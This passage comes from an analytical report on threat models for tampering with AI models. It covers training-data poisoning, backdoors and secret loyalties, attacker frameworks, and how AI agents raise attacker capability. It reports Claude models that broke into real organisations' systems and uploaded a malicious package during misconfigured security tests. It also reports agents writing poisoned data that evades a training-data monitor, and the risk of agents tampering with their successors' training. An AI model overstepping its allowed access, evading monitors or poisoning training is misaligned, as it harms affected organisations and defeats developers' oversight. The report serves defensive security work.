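| Who | What they know | What they can change |
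|---|---|---|
| Someone who downloads open weights | The whole finished model, but usually not its training data | Their own copy |
| A thief who copies secret weights | The same | Their own copy |
| A stranger who posts text on the web | Almost nothing about the developer's systems | Possibly the original, through public training data |
| An outside supplier of post-training data | What the developer asked for | Possibly the original, through private training data |
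| An engineer on the training team | Nearly everything | The original |

Someone who downloads open weights can study every number in the model but can change only their own copy. Even if they publish the altered copy, people who use the original are unaffected. A stranger whose text may end up in the original's training data knows far less about the model. A scale from black-box to white-box therefore ranks the downloader well above the stranger, although the stranger is better placed to alter a model with millions of users.

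By NIST's definition, a white-box attacker knows the training data as well as the weights, so someone who downloads all the weights but has none of the data is a grey-box attacker.

Knowledge still helps people who have write access. A supplier who knows which base model the developer will train can practise on a copy. But knowledge can't replace write access, so the thief in the table is no closer to altering the developer's model.

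Reese and colleagues' TrojAI report contains an example of this confusion. In the overview of backdoors, they write that data poisoning "often assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker can manipulate the training dataset", using a term for complete knowledge to mean write access to one component. Later, they describe how attackers could poison web-scale training sets without direct access to the models, for instance by buying expired domains that a dataset still points to. Each passage makes sense separately, but a reader who takes "white-box" in its usual sense would conclude from the overview that poisoning is mainly an insider attack.

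An early attack on neural networks, described in the report's history of the field, fits the white-box and black-box labels no better. The researchers had full knowledge of a model's weights and could change their copy of the model, but they had none of its training data. They reconstructed artificial data from the weights, used it to train a backdoor into the model, and could then have passed the altered model on.

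Other authors use the terms just as loosely. Apruzzese and colleagues collected definitions from published papers. One team called an attacker that knew everything about a model except its training data "white-box", while another called almost the same attacker "grey-box". A third team wrote in a single sentence that its attacker had no access to the target model and had access to it through an interface. *SoK*, Suri and Suya's review of over 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, also found differing assumptions about what the attacker knows.

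For language models, "white-box" can now include permission to change the model. Rando and colleagues explain that the strongest attackers in older research could read a model's weights but could not alter how the model worked. Researchers now often let the attacker fine-tune the model or delete parts of it, because the usual worry is that someone will strip the safeguards from their own copy to get harmful information. Testing an image classifier this way would be pointless, since the attacker could simply train it to be wrong. The attacker can normally change only a copy that harms nobody else unless they pass it on or use what it produces.

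### More exact descriptions of access

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the box terms. They suggest that researchers describe the attacker's knowledge as perfect, limited or zero, and state whether the attacker can read or write to each component of the system. One of their examples is an attacker who can write to the training data but has no access to anything else. That is almost exactly the position of the stranger posting web text, which neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes well.

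Suciu and colleagues had already proposed a scheme called FAIL, after the four things it records:

- Features: which of the properties that the model examines are known to the attacker.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning method and its settings.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can modify.

They tested the scheme with a poisoning attack that tries to make a classifier mislabel one chosen item without changing its other predictions. The attacker can add examples but cannot choose their labels. When the attacker had full knowledge, the attack worked about half the time against a detector of malicious Android apps, using at most 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set. When the attacker knew only 20% or 60% of the detector's features, it worked at most 12% of the time.

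Secrecy did much less to protect a neural network that classified images. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded 70% of the time using an average of 16 poisoned images, and hiding the network's design made little difference. Hiding the outer part of each image also did little. This is probably because the middle of an image still has most of what identifies it, whereas a stand-in for the app detector was a poor copy when it lacked many of the detector's 545,333 features.

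Suciu and colleagues also tried a well-known attack on a finished image classifier. It succeeded 80% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge, but only 19% when the attacker had to replace part of the training data with similar images. The two image experiments used different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that knowledge can matter much more for fooling a finished model than for poisoning one.

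What the attacker could change mattered more in some of the other tests. Poisoning a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach worked 63% of the time when the attacker could influence many of the relevant features and 5% when the attacker could influence few. Poisoning a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit worked only 6% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge. The attacker could post tweets about a flaw but could not edit the official databases that supplied the other features. The image classifier was again an exception, since limiting which pixels the attacker could alter made the poison blend in better and slightly raised its success.

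The team also checked whether poisoned apps would get the harmless label that the attack depends on. They built 19,632 altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, which the detector's makers had used for labelling. Some of the original apps no longer counted as harmless there, but 89% of the altered versions of the rest kept the label. Outsiders can therefore sometimes rely on the victim's own labelling to mark poisoned apps as harmless, at least when the changes are small.

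FAIL is an improvement because it makes the attacker's power to change data a separate dimension, but it needs adapting before anyone can use it to grade people who tamper with language models. A language model reads plain text, so it has no list of secret features, and the nearest equivalent is probably the developer's filters. Leverage describes which parts of an example the attacker can alter, not whether the example goes into public pre-training data or a private post-training set. Suciu and colleagues count the number of examples as a further limit, part of the attacker's budget.

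More recently, *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into tiers for products that combine several language models with databases and other software. (This is a different Banerjee from the co-author of *AI Integrity*.) A remote attacker can only send queries and add files that affect no other customer. A privileged attacker controls some part of the system, such as a model, a database or the store of tools that an agent uses. A hardware attacker can interfere with the machines, for example by flipping bits in memory or measuring power use. Attackers can move up a tier, as when a remote attacker exploits a software flaw to gain privileges.

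The tiers cover the ordinary software and hardware around a model, which box labels usually leave out, but they have the same problem as the box labels when the target is training. The privileged tier groups people who have white-box access to a model with people who control its training data. The stranger posting web text fits none of the tiers, because they can do more than a remote attacker but have no privileges. A hardware attacker, whom Banerjee and colleagues call the most lethal, may be able to disrupt a running model but have no way to influence how the next one is trained.

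### Cost and motive

An exact account of what an attacker knows and can access doesn't establish whether anyone would carry out the attack. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that researchers mostly ignore this. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 27% never mentioned cost. In a presentation of the work, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) added that only three papers gave a dollar figure and none counted human effort.

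Researchers tend to measure the effort behind a black-box attack by counting queries, which can be very misleading. The phishing contest used query counts to rank its four perfect scores. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries, but they waited to see how others did and finished on the last of 42 days. The third-placed entrant used 608 queries, worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982 and probably automated most of the work. Counting poisoned documents has the same weakness, because it leaves out the work of designing them, getting them past filters and finding out whether they did anything.

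Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for sophisticated attacks in practice. A security company gave them pages from July 2022 that had confused its phishing detector, and they picked out 100 that might have been designed to confuse it. The phishers had blurred or stretched logos, cropped images and left out company names, none of which requires knowledge of the model. The team could not rule out that someone had computed a gradient, but saw no reason why anyone would have. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that real intruders use gradients to avoid detection.

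An attacker has reason to act if pB > C + qL, where p is the chance of success, B the benefit, C the cost, q the chance of getting caught and L the loss if caught. The terms white-box and black-box describe some of what determines p and C, but not B, q or L. In a threat model based on these terms, two engineers with identical access to a training system are the same attacker, even if one is content and the other is in debt to a foreign intelligence service.

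This criticism applies to tampering only in part. Criminals have simpler options than backdoors, such as putting malware in model files. When Reese and colleagues' programme ran its detection methods on models from public repositories, it found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems, although those methods are weak on large models. But posting text on the web is also simple and needs no gradients. If real attackers prefer simple methods that work without inside knowledge, there is reason to take web poisoning more seriously than the elaborate attacks that fill the literature.

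*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared academic threat models with the experience of 271 people who work with AI. It found that research on poisoning and backdoors assumed attackers could alter an impractically large fraction of the training data. The later 250-document result resolves this criticism for crude backdoors, but not for backdoors that are more useful to an attacker, which have so far needed far more poisoned data.

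The usual justification for worst-case assumptions is that they serve a different purpose. Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case and evaluate defences. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this for research, but they object to companies spending money on unlikely attacks before common ones. They also want more work on defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, who are the more likely threat.

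Both sides can be right, as long as nobody treats a test of a defence as a prediction of who will attack. A developer testing a filter for training data should assume that the attacker has read its code, because a filter that looks for particular phrases is useless against someone who knows them. But the developer should not assume that the attacker can change everything, since no filter helps against someone who can replace the finished weights. The sensible worst case for training is an attacker who knows everything about the process but has a stated, limited power to change it. The developer can repeat the test for each component that someone might reach.

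## Do actor lists and multi-attribute profiles describe tamperers better than one scale?

RAND's levels and the white-box and black-box labels leave out motive, which helps determine whether anyone attacks at all. Two newer approaches replace the single scale. Banerjee and Aarne list types of actor and give each a motive, while Zhang grades an attacker on six separate attributes. The list is more useful for assessing motive, and the grades are more useful for assessing ability. But Zhang's grades barely cover the power to change a developer's data, code or weights, which a tamperer needs most.

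### Four types of actor

Banerjee and Aarne name four main threats to the integrity of AI models:

| Actor | Motive | Access | How likely to try | If caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states | Geopolitical competition, intelligence, sabotage | Hacking, recruited insiders, suppliers, tricking staff | Most likely | Diplomatic costs, sanctions, retaliation |
| Insiders, including executives | Ideology, foreign recruitment, personal grievance | Direct access to training systems and data | Moderately likely | Prosecution, civil liability |
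| Misaligned AI agents | Goals that emerged during training | Direct access, if the developer uses them for its own work | No rating; probably not yet capable | Retraining or shutdown |
| Terrorist organisations | A political agenda, military advantage | Public datasets | Moderately likely, with less chance of success than a state | Military retaliation, prosecution |

States rank first because they have the motive, the money and a record of similar operations, such as the Triton malware attack, which targeted industrial control systems. But even a rich state has a limited stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and may not want to use one up on an AI company. The precedents are all attacks on other kinds of technology, so the ranking rests on motive and general ability, not on any case of a state altering a model.

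A case at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is a more direct precedent for insider tampering. TechNode (2024) reports that the company sued a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that the intern tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. Fortune (2024) describes social media posts that put the damage at up to $10 million and accused an employee of feigning ignorance in meetings about the problem. ByteDance says the tampering affected one research project and none of its official ones. The intern did not immediately respond to questions, according to Insurance Journal (2024), so the public account is mostly the company's. If that account is accurate, an intern disrupted training over a grievance despite the risk of punishment, but this is still very different from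 planting a hidden behaviour.

Insiders who tamper with a model may also face less legal risk than it seems. Banerjee and Aarne explain that US economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably charge other insiders under the main computer-crime law, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has ruled on whether that law covers employees who altered a model using access they were allowed to have.

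They single out executives because senior leaders can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. An executive who expected the company to build an extremely powerful system might want it to have a secret loyalty. The evidence is an analogy with the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron. Volkswagen is the closest match, since its cars ran software that recognised an official emissions test and cut emissions properly only then. An executive would probably still need the people who train models to help, or at least not to notice. Junior engineers already have hands-on access and attract less notice.

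Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups to try crude poisoning of public data because these groups have little money or skill. They also expect defenders to catch it fairly easily. Graf and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, pointing out that an attacker can choose an easier target, such as a developer that publishes its data sources and filters, or a model for a language with little text online, where the same amount of poison makes up more of the total. It is not yet clear how much either choice would help the attacker. Targeting a language with little text probably helps more with shifting a model's opinions than with planting crude backdoors, which seem to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

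Some of the best-known attackers fit none of the list's four types. They include Pliny the Liberator, whose planted text is Banerjee and Aarne's main example of a real attack, and the forum users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to abuse people. STIX 2.1, a standard format for sharing information about cyberattacks from the standards body OASIS (2025), has a broader list of 13 types, including activists, competitors, hackers who break in for the thrill, and "sensationalists" who want to embarrass their target. One attacker can belong to several types.

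STIX also has a separate list of motives, which includes notoriety. OASIS observes that people who want notoriety don't prioritize staying hidden. That may be why so many of the known attempts come from them, which is a reason not to treat those attempts as typical.

### Would criminals tamper for money?

Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their main list. They argue that tampering pays little compared with ransomware, data theft or stealing the weights, and that the likely profit doesn't justify the skill required.

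They concede one way an attacker could make money. If hedge funds rely on language models for analysis, an attacker could poison a model to be too optimistic about certain shares, buy those shares first, and profit when the model's advice pushes up the price. They doubt this would pay, because it is hard to predict how far traders would follow the model, regulators look for unusual trading, and the attacker would have to time the purchase correctly.

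A rough calculation supports them. For the scheme to work, the poison has to survive training, the right firms have to use that model, its advice has to move the price, and the attacker has to hold the shares at the right moment. If these four steps were independent and each had a 30% chance, the scheme would work less than 1% of the time. Few gangs would wait months for those odds when they could use ransomware instead.

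Extortion fits the argument less well. A gang that had broken into a developer's systems could prove that it had been able to change the training data, then demand money. It wouldn't need to know how to make a behaviour survive training, because the developer would struggle to show that the model was clean. Banerjee and Aarne themselves say that having to restart a training run would be financially catastrophic.

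Ransomware is probably still a better way to make money than tampering with a model and extorting its developer. Ransomware victims can see that their files are locked and can check whether payment has unlocked them. A developer who paid a tamperer would have to trust the tamperer's account of what had changed. A developer with clean copies of its data and saved versions of the model could refuse to pay and restore them to a point before the break-in.

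Selling access is a more serious problem for the exclusion, because a gang could break into a developer's systems and sell the access to someone with a political motive. The gang would be paid for the break-in whether or not the tampering worked. OASIS lists hackers-for-hire as a separate type and notes that they often attack targets chosen by someone else. It also distinguishes the sponsor, who funds an attack, from the agent, who carries it out.

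Banerjee and Aarne are probably right about criminals who tamper for their own profit, but their argument doesn't cover criminals working for a state. They already accept that a foreign intelligence service may recruit an insider, and they could treat criminals the same way. Their advice partly does so, because they propose three levels of integrity protection, based on RAND's security levels, and the lowest is supposed to stop crime syndicates as well as disgruntled employees.

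### Skill without money

An actor's type says little about ability, since one criminal may write new attack tools while another only runs them. STIX therefore grades sophistication separately, in seven levels:

| Level | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| None | Runs tools without understanding them |
| Minimal | Uses well-known scripts against known weaknesses |
| Intermediate | Uses existing toolkits well and plans the attack |
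| Advanced | Builds tools to exploit publicly known flaws |
| Expert | Also attacks flaws that are not yet known |
| Innovator | Works in a well-funded team that discovers flaws and invents new attacks |
| Strategic | As a state, plants weaknesses in commercial products or their supply chains |

OASIS grades an attacker's resources separately from skill, on six levels from an individual to a government, because a brilliant attacker may have almost no money and one with minimal skill may have the backing of an organised crime ring. RAND's levels combine skill and resources, so neither of these attackers fits them well.

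STIX rates skill separately from resources, but its top two skill levels mix them. "Innovator" includes being well funded, and "strategic" is only for states. The "strategic" level is also a poor guide to who could tamper with AI models. Planting a weakness in a commercial product during its manufacture usually takes a state's resources, but a contractor who supplies training examples for an AI model has a chance to do something similar as part of the job, and may have no hacking skill. STIX also has no level for skill in training models.

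### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang adapts the STIX levels to AI and adds five more attributes, drawing on RAND's work and on research into terrorism, weapons and cyberattacks. An attacker's profile is a list of six grades, such as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4].

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | 1 prompts a model; 2 runs one independently; 3 builds tools and workflows around it; 4 changes its weights; 5 makes breakthroughs |
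| Prior domain knowledge (P) | 1 none; 2 knows the concepts; 3 can plan an approach; 4 works and solves problems independently; 5 has mastered the field |
| Organisational capacity (C) | 1 one person or a tiny cluster; 2 a small informal group; 3 a group with defined roles; 4 central command; 5 a lasting institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure (I) | 1 public resources; 2 restricted or institutional access; 3 its own purpose-built systems; 4 large, permanent facilities |
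| Financial capacity (F) | 1 under $1,000; 2 up to $50,000; 3 up to $1 million; 4 up to $10 million; 5 more |
| Time horizon (T) | 1 under a day; 2 up to a week; 3 up to a month; 4 up to six months; 5 longer |

Zhang based some of these boundaries on real cases. For example, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, which fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that terrorists have small budgets. The attacks of September 11 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. For the tier from $1 million to $10 million, Zhang uses the ransomware gang Conti, which spent $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. The highest money tier is based on much less data, and Zhang calls it preliminary.

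Zhang's fourth tier of technical sophistication, "Expert", matters most for tampering. It covers anyone who can change a model's weights, whether by ordinary fine-tuning, training with rewards, editing out a model's refusals, or pre-training a model from scratch. These methods differ enormously in difficulty. Zhang checked the tiers against university and online courses, and students now learn fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues' poisoning runs took at most 36 chip-hours each, or roughly a hundred dollars at normal rental prices. With a company's fine-tuning service, the customer only uploads examples and the company adjusts the weights.

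An ordinary practitioner who fine-tunes models therefore reaches the same tier as a specialist who could pre-train one. This grouping is reasonable if the worry is someone stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model, since basic fine-tuning may be enough. It is much less useful for grading tamperers, because making a hidden behaviour survive someone else's training is much harder than changing one's own copy. The tiers are also only roughly cumulative, as Zhang says. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change weights (tier 4) without knowing how to run a model independently (tier 2).

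### How developers describe attackers

Zhang proposes a shared vocabulary because AI developers don't have one. Of the twelve developers whose safety policies Zhang surveyed in April 2026, four (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) described no attacker for either weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Anthropic described attackers for weapons but not for cyberattacks.

The most specific description came from Magic, a company that makes coding models. Its policy describes a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. A tester can work within those limits, but would have to decide how much skill or money to assume for Microsoft's "low-skilled actor" or Google DeepMind's "well-resourced state actors". Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions, even though they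 cannot recall a model once they release it.

Zhang argues that two companies' test results aren't comparable if the companies assumed different attackers. The same is true of tests for tampering. A data filter that stops a hobbyist's poisoned web pages may fail against a supplier who has studied the filter, so a claim that the filter works means little without a description of the attacker.

The survey covers only people who would misuse a model to cause harm, so it doesn't show that developers ignore tampering. A company can describe those people vaguely and still plan carefully for insiders in its security measures, as Anthropic does.

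### An engineer and a criminal group

A disgruntled engineer who works on post-training at an AI company and a well-funded criminal group of twelve people both rank at about OC3 on RAND's scale, since that level combines insiders with crime syndicates. Zhang's attributes distinguish them. The grades below are illustrative, and domain knowledge here means knowledge of hacking, one of the fields Zhang had in mind.

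| Attribute | Disgruntled engineer | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | S4: trains models for a living | S3: builds tools around models but doesn't train them |
| Domain knowledge | P2: knows the basic ideas of hacking | P4: breaks into networks without help |
| Organisation | C1: works alone | C3: has defined roles |
| Infrastructure | I2: uses the employer's systems | I3: owns its servers and tools |
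| Money | F1: needs almost none | F3: has up to $1 million |
| Time | T4: several months | T4: several months |

A single level doesn't show what each of them lacks. The engineer can already put examples into the training data and knows how models respond to them, but has to keep colleagues from noticing. The criminals know how to get into the company's network, but would then need someone who understands training. Banerjee and Aarne treat the combination of hacking and training skills as rare even among professionals. They propose testing developers' defences in separate exercises, with one team breaking into the systems and another attacking the model.

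The profiles also suggest how the two could work together. The group has money and the engineer has access, so if the group bribed the engineer, the pair would have nearly everything that either lacks alone.

### What the six grades leave out

The infrastructure row grades the criminal group above the engineer, which is the wrong order for tampering. Zhang mentions an insider's position only as one example of tier 2, alongside university laboratories and regulated materials. Tier 3 is higher because its members own their equipment and nobody can take it away, which makes sense for someone building a weapon. But a tamperer has to reach somebody else's systems, and the criminals' own servers don't get them closer to the training data. Adding up the grades makes the problem worse, since the engineer scores 14 and the group scores 20.

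Other attributes fit tampering awkwardly because Zhang designed them for weapons and cyber misuse. Domain knowledge refers to fields such as biology or hacking, but the relevant field for tampering is machine learning, which technical sophistication already partly covers. Time horizon is also unclear, because someone might post poisoned text in an afternoon and wait a year for a developer to train on it, which could count as either the lowest tier or the highest.

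Zhang also deliberately leaves out the attacker's identity, and none of the six attributes covers motive or the consequences of getting caught. A defender would have to take those details from a list like Banerjee and Aarne's, and add a separate entry for what the attacker can change and how much.

Even a complete profile wouldn't rank attackers. One attacker clearly outranks another only if it is at least as high on every attribute, which is true of neither the engineer nor the group. If all 12,500 possible profiles (5⁵ × 4) were equally common, one attacker would match or beat another on all six attributes with a probability of 0.6⁵ × 0.625, or about 5%. Either attacker could come out ahead, so only about one pair in ten would have a clear order. The real share is probably higher, because large organisations also tend to have more money and better equipment.

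Zhang wants the profiles for designing tests, where ranking attackers hardly matters because a tester can pick one attacker and build the test around it. A company dividing a security budget does need a ranking, and the right one depends on what it is protecting. For private post-training data, an engineer with access but no money may deserve more attention than a gang with a million dollars. For public web text, the engineer's access matters much less, and the bigger concern is whoever can publish the most.

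## Does help from AI systems change which attackers are capable?

AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can now do much of the expert work that the frameworks use to tell attackers apart. They can write code, look for security flaws, train models and write training data, so an attacker who uses them needs fewer people and less skill. But agents help much less with getting write access to somebody else's data, code or weights, which is what a tamperer needs most.

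### Counting people when agents do the work

RAND defines its levels in people, time and dollars, but they remain meaningful when attackers can use cheap AI labour, because each definition is a comparison. In the wording that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, an OC3 operation is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" ten experienced professionals working for several months. One person whose agents achieve as much is therefore running an OC3 operation. But a defender can no longer infer a group's level from its size, or assume that one person with $10,000 can manage only OC2.

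The definition also leaves open whether the ten professionals have agents. RAND wrote it in 2024, when agents were much weaker. If attackers are compared with the professionals of 2024, they move up the scale as agents improve, and many more reach OC3. If they are compared with today's professionals, they keep their levels but are more dangerous at each one, and the SL3 defences that experts chose in 2024 may no longer stop an OC3 operation. Either reading is workable, but a company that claims protection against OC3 should state which one it means.

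Agents complicate Zhang's grades of technical sophistication more, because those grades depend on what the attacker does with a model. Someone who only prompts a model is in the lowest of the five tiers, and someone who changes a model's weights is in the fourth. A person who prompts an agent to fine-tune a model seems to belong in both tiers.

### An OC3 operation with fewer people

Suppose ten professionals work for five months and spend the full $1 million that RAND allows at OC3. If each of their 50 person-months costs $10,000, pay takes half the budget, and the rest goes on servers, tools and bribes. If AI agents replace 35 of those person-months at an assumed $1,000 each, and people spend five person-months directing and checking the agents, the group needs 20 person-months of human work, or four people for five months. With other spending unchanged, the total falls to $735,000.

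| Part of the definition | Ten professionals | With agents | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ten | Four | A lot |
| Expertise | Ten experienced specialists | Fewer specialists, but someone has to judge the agents' work | Partly |
| Time | Five months | Possibly less, though agents can't shorten the wait for a target to respond | Partly |
| Budget | $1 million | $735,000 | By about a quarter |
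| Existing attack infrastructure | Major | Major, though agents can help to run it | Hardly |
| Access to the target at the start | None | None | No |

The prices are invented, but the budget will usually fall by less than the headcount, because some of the money never paid for labour.

The group could instead keep all ten people and attempt a larger operation. An OC4 operation has the labour of 100 people for a year, or 1,200 person-months. If the ten work for the whole year and agents supply the other 1,080 person-months at the same price, the labour costs about $2.3 million, well below RAND's $10 million. Even with the workforce of a state operation, the group still can't intercept communications networks, and no government protects its members from arrest.

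The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that tampering with hardware on its way to a company was much harder for attackers at OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long local presence. AI help with writing code does little to provide any of these. The same experts worried most about human intelligence, which means using people to get secrets. AI agents could help attackers find and approach an employee, but the employee would still have to agree to cooperate.

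### Can agents do the machine-learning work?

RAND's levels don't count skill in training models, and Banerjee and Aarne think attackers rarely have both that skill and hacking skill. Agents may make the combination much more common. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery, while largely preserving its general ability. The agents proposed the training methods and the data. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours, and starting the agents from human ideas did not help. A training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, which suits agents because they can try one idea after another.

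*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a longer paper on the work, adds a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 took over the post-training of an early version of a leading model, Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought the early version close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures. Published recipes for open-weight models use a hundred to a thousand times as much data for this stage.

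A tamperer needs much the same skill for the opposite purpose, to change one behaviour with little data and leave everything else intact. But the agents in this study could score every attempt on public benchmarks, while a tamperer who wanted to give a model a hidden loyalty would also have to build the test. The study also compares agents with experts, so it doesn't measure how much an agent helps a novice, who might not notice the agent's mistakes.

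In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) came much closer to an attack. They asked Claude for training data that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. They let Claude practise against the monitor, and Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The team called the contest deliberately one-sided and never deployed the resulting models. They wanted to find weaknesses in the monitor before somebody else did.

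This is good evidence that agents can write harmful data that looks harmless, which used to take a specialist. It is weaker evidence about outsiders, because Claude could practise against the monitor, whereas a stranger who posts text on the web gets no feedback from a company's filters. The people best placed to copy the experiment are insiders, or suppliers who learn which of their batches the company rejects. They would also face the company's other defences. The experiment also produced a misaligned model, not one that served a particular person.

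### Who can get such an agent?

Anthropic's researchers could tell Claude to write harmful data, but a customer who asks a commercial model for the same thing may be refused and lose their account. Open-weight models remove that obstacle because, as Zhang explains, people who download the weights can train away the refusals and switch off outside monitoring.

A developer can keep some control over a new ability roughly until open-weight models catch up. Zhang cites an estimate that this takes six months to a year, and adds that in some domains open-weight models already seem to match or surpass closed ones. An assessment that rates amateurs as harmless because only supervised models can help them may therefore be out of date within a year.

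### Can agents break in?

Most estimates of how AI helps hackers concern ordinary cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing at OC1 to espionage at OC5. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, with and without AI. Nine human experts made estimates for one of the attacks. For the full set, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

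AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases, though the team had left out attacks where they expected AI to make no real difference. They found no consistent tendency for AI to help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. This goes against, but doesn't refute, a common worry, which Banerjee and Aarne share, that AI tools will let many moderately skilled attackers do what only states could do before. The estimates depend on two hacking benchmarks, on which the best models of the time solved about 60% and 12.5% of the tasks, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Agents are much better now, and none of the nine attacks involves tampering with a model.

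A real intrusion in October 2026 gives a better idea of what agents can do against an AI company. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how agents from Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, got in through third-party software. A fuller account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), draws on the Washington Post, which saw a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Its agents found a way in within 12 hours and reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced models.

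Anthropic confirms the intrusion but says it was limited to parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. According to the company, Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. The agents reached some business contacts and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the code for Anthropic's AI systems or any model weights. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

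Cathedral calls this a wake-up call, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced AI developers. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not fully disclose what it had done. Cathedral maintains that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that, although every company struggles with outside software, Anthropic could have handled it better.

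The most important fact for tampering is that the agents gained real access, but not to training data, training code or weights. The salary details and internal chats they found might still help somebody go further by suggesting which employee to approach. The case is hard to place on RAND's scale. Twelve hours is less time than RAND allows an amateur, but professionals directed the work, and nobody has published what the agents cost. Cathedral also had the target's permission to look for flaws, which criminals lack.

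### Why access becomes the limit

Murray and colleagues assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does. If a tamperer has to get write access, with chance a, and then complete three technical steps (getting past the filters, surviving training and passing the tests), each with chance t, and the steps are independent, the overall chance is

P = a × t³.

The table uses invented values to show what happens when agents raise t to 90% for everyone.

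| Attacker | Write access (a) | t without agents | P without agents | P with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside criminal group | 10% | 30% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Data supplier who can't train models | 100% | 30% | 3% | 73% |
| Post-training engineer | 100% | 70% | 34% | 73% |

The criminal group succeeds far more often than before, but its chance of success can never exceed 10%, however good its agents are at machine learning. Agents that are good at hacking could raise that limit, and if it rose to 20%, the group would succeed about 15% of the time. The supplier gains the most. Access without skill used to be of little use, but agents make the supplier as capable as the engineer. A company that watches its researchers closely should therefore put more effort into watching contractors and system administrators who can also change what goes into training.

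The real value of t is probably far below 90% for anything as ambitious as a secret loyalty, with or without agents, because nobody has published a way to build a broad one.

### When the agent is the attacker

AI companies also use agents for their own coding and research, so some agents already have an insider's access. Such an agent doesn't need a budget or anyone to hire it. Banerjee and Aarne worry that one with its own goals might tamper with its successor's training to pass those goals on. They thought models might soon be able to do this.

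Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had given them access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository from which developers take software components. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt to hide what they did.

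Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to lapses in the company's own operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and the models' willingness to do harm for a narrow task. It also mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. There is no evidence in any of these cases that a model tried to alter another model's training.

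Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It came across the fourth, from January, only in August, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The delay suggests that even a company with full records of its agents can overlook an intrusion for months. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. Four cases in 481 million does not measure how often a model would misbehave, because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign that the model could have reached the internet.

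Among the frameworks, only Banerjee and Aarne's list has a class for AI agents, and that class doesn't quite fit these incidents. They define it by goals that emerge in training and conflict with the developer's. The models in the tests were pursuing the task they had been given, but went too far. A defender who prepares only for an agent that secretly pursues its own goals could miss one that alters a training set because that seemed the quickest way to finish its task.

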